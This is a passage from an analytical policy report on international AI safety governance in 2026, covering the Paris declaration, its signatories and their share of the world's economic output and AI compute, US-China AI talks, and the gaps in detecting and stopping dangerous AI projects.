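Companies rarely ask governments to restrain them, and their testimony should help persuade ministers who think the danger is science fiction. It is weaker evidence that the companies would accept a particular limit, because a developer gives up nothing by supporting rules in general until someone proposes a limit that its next model would exceed.

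The Council is the only body in the table with legal authority over every country. It can order sanctions or authorise force even against a state that has joined none of the groupings. But it has no AI inspectors, and the two states with the most frontier AI can each veto a resolution. Barrot calls the meeting the first step in an effort to regulate AI that will take time but is irreversible. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group was more guarded in Borenstein and Peltz's earlier report, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026), where his view was that the UN is not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

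### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and published a declaration that both governments and companies signed. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration as a way to put earlier promises into practice, including the Seoul commitments and the Norwegian-Finnish Call.

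The list of signatories was still changing after the announcement. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the first day, has six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies. The latest official list, dated 10 November, is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

- The nine states are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
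- The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

This list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch versions add verification.

The signatories make three commitments. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They will hold everyone in the industry responsible for their part, with developers following the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will share information about incidents and set up early warnings, with confidential channels for whistleblowers.

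In one promise that goes further than the Call, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the period when the July accidents happened.

The promise on outside testing is much looser. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so presumably the developer does. It also does not specify whether testers get the weights or only customer access, whether they test before or after release, or what happens if they find something alarming. A company could plausibly claim to comply without changing anything, because the promised support need only be consistent with existing practices.

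The commitment to national standards has a similar weakness because it depends on how strong those standards are. The EU's AI Act gives it some force for models sold in Europe, since the Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Models that American companies keep in-house fall under the authority of the US government, which has so far preferred voluntary requests to legal requirements.

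On incidents, the signatories recognise "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and agree to explore whether a new mechanism would help, but they do not create a duty to report.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports CeSIA's criticism that the declaration lacks teeth and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. This is fair, because the signatories have not agreed on a level of danger at which a model must be stopped, or on a penalty for carrying on. A defender could reply that stronger terms would have attracted fewer signatories, and that there is some value in having OpenAI, Anthropic and nine governments sign one text about loss of control. The declaration could become the basis for a stronger agreement, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone. But the Vienna conference also set a target date for a protocol, and the Paris text sets no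 dates.

It also lacks most of the companies that matter. Only two of the five leading American developers signed, and Google and Meta are among those that did not. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft signed. No Chinese company signed, and neither did any company that makes chips, memory or lithography machines.

### How much of the world has signed

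Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call and the Paris declaration. According to the Finnish and Dutch lists, 24 countries signed at least one of the two documents. Together, these 24 have roughly a quarter of the world's economic output and 9 per cent of its people.

The proposed middle-power agreement would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of both world population and economic output. The 24 would meet the output threshold but fall far short on population. Counting the whole EU, because the president of the Commission signed the Call, would raise their population share only to about 12 per cent.

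The signatories' coverage looks worse when measured by compute. The United States and China host about 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, so the signatories would host no more than about 18 per cent even if every other country had signed.

The 24 include the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and Japan, which makes chip-making equipment. But South Korea, Taiwan and the United States hold the leverage that would work within months, and none of them signed either text.

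### Two plans for 2027

Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reports that António Guterres pressed governments in late November to create a worldwide safety framework within a year. That schedule is demanding but not absurd. The Proliferation Security Initiative took nine months from the event that prompted it, and the landmine treaty took fourteen from Axworthy's invitation. Neither waited for a reluctant great power. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so holding governments to the deadline will fall to his successor.

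Britain is better placed to broker a deal. It leads the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to that year's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement.

Unlike the other forums, the G20 has the United States, China and South Korea as members, and their leaders attend its summits. It also has a record of building institutions after a shock. At a summit chaired by Britain in April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, its leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which reviews members' financial rules even though no treaty established it.

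But in 2009 every member was losing money and wanted the losses to stop. The G20 works by consensus, so an AI agreement would contain only what the least willing member could accept. Agreement on common testing methods looks possible under that rule, but agreement on a limit on training does not unless the US government changes its position.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The day before the Security Council met, President Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control AI. At the meeting, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global governance. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits.

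*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that after his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a company after an accident, but they can do little to prevent one and have no power over a laboratory in another country.

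Beijing sounds more willing but has offered little more. Xi says AI must stay "under human control". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forces others to take sides. He also urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does.

That last point would be an obstacle even without any rivalry. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Paris signatories acknowledge this risk but say they also want to preserve the benefits of openness. A coalition with a capability threshold would have to forbid open release at some level above it, and China would then have to give up a policy that wins it customers and friends. But a government that is serious about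 human control has its own reasons not to give everyone its most capable system.

Neither China nor the United States has offered to accept a limit on its own AI training, but the two governments are talking. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the two presidents agreed on the incident channel at their summit a few days later. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes a one-page Chinese statement with little detail, and a dialogue on AI to follow in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

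The American tone softened a little in November. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, joined the Paris discussions, although the United States did not sign. The next day in New York, he said the US-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The dialogue was due to advance when the two presidents met in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said new areas of risk management would need attention as the technology advanced.

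Exchanging test methods is a sensible place to start, but the channel was still mostly an intention. On 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The dialogue also grew out of trade negotiations, and the treasury secretary is its public face, so a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could end it. At the September summit the presidents extended their trade truce by two months. The dialogue would be more likely to survive a crisis if it had its own institution, separate from the trade talks.

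### Groupings with other purposes

Pax Silica, the grouping with the most power over AI development, aims to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres and to make its members less dependent on China. It has nothing to do with safety. The United States launched the pact in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. Taiwan and the Netherlands took part in the first meeting but did not sign there.

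Four of the five states that a coalition needs therefore attended the meeting, which was held because of the fifth. Together, the four could deny advanced chips, memory and lithography machines to almost anybody. If they attached safety conditions to those exports, they would have begun the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. At present, the pact's members help one another build more AI, faster, and a country qualifies for membership by being a trusted supplier or customer rather than by regulating its laboratories. The pact would also make little sense without the United States.

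China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China emphasises shared technology, training for developing countries, and a bigger voice for them in writing the rules. This appeals to the many governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, and the Norwegian-Finnish Call makes a point of addressing them too. But such an organisation would have no power over American developers, and it is hard to imagine China inviting it to inspect Chinese ones.

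In 2026 Brookings described a growing split between the United States and China in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A coalition can survive two camps with separate institutions, since the Soviet Union and the United States led rival alliances when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But such camps make it harder for a country like Singapore or South Korea to join anything that one side regards as the other's.

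The White House also has an accord with six AI companies. Arrangements like this could substantially reduce risk. In the earlier example of ten developers who each run a 5 per cent risk, the total risk would fall from 40 per cent to about 21 per cent if six of them cut their own risk tenfold. Almost all of the remaining risk would come from the other four, which the accord cannot bind. A later president could also drop the accord.

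In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter is a request, so it has no members or powers to assess against the conditions. But it suggests that a sizeable minority of the people who would notice a dangerous project already want governments involved. MIRI put the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, though some signatories may not be technical. The whistleblower channels in the Paris declaration would give these employees a way to report such a project.

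### What is missing, condition by condition

**Detection.** No grouping has the right to enter a data centre. Everything governments learned about the summer's accidents depended on companies investigating themselves or noticing an intruder, and then disclosing it. The testing network, the Paris declaration and the US-China channel would all help people share such reports if they are willing to make them, but none would reveal a developer who kept quiet. No grouping keeps a register of where the large clusters of chips are. Technology is only part of the problem, because the methods that rely on people are ready now but governments have not agreed whom the inspectors would work for.

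**Stopping.** The means exist, but no AI safety coalition holds them. Suppose the technician from the textile mill had gone to a Norwegian embassy in December 2026. Norway signed both the Call and the Paris declaration, so it is as committed as any government. It could tell the other Paris signatories, who have promised to share warnings but have not said how. The institution described in the Call, which would convene states, does not exist. Norway could write to the Security Council, but the five permanent members would have to agree. Most likely it would phone the US government, which could put pressure on the host government and the chip dealers. The outcome would then depend on whether that administration thought the matter important.

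Governments have promised or requested **trigger** thresholds at least twice, in Seoul in 2024 and in the Call in 2026, without proposing a figure. The US-China channel also needs a threshold, because the two sides will have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Someone must also judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but no text names who would do this, and the Paris wording on outside evaluation leaves that judgement largely to the company that built the model.

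**Durability.** Every grouping that could act against a dangerous project relies on the United States, and American policy has already reversed once. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, but fifteen months later, after an election, it refused to sign the much milder text in Paris. Britain also refused the Paris text, then signed the next Paris declaration 21 months later. None of these documents contains a penalty for a government that changes its position.
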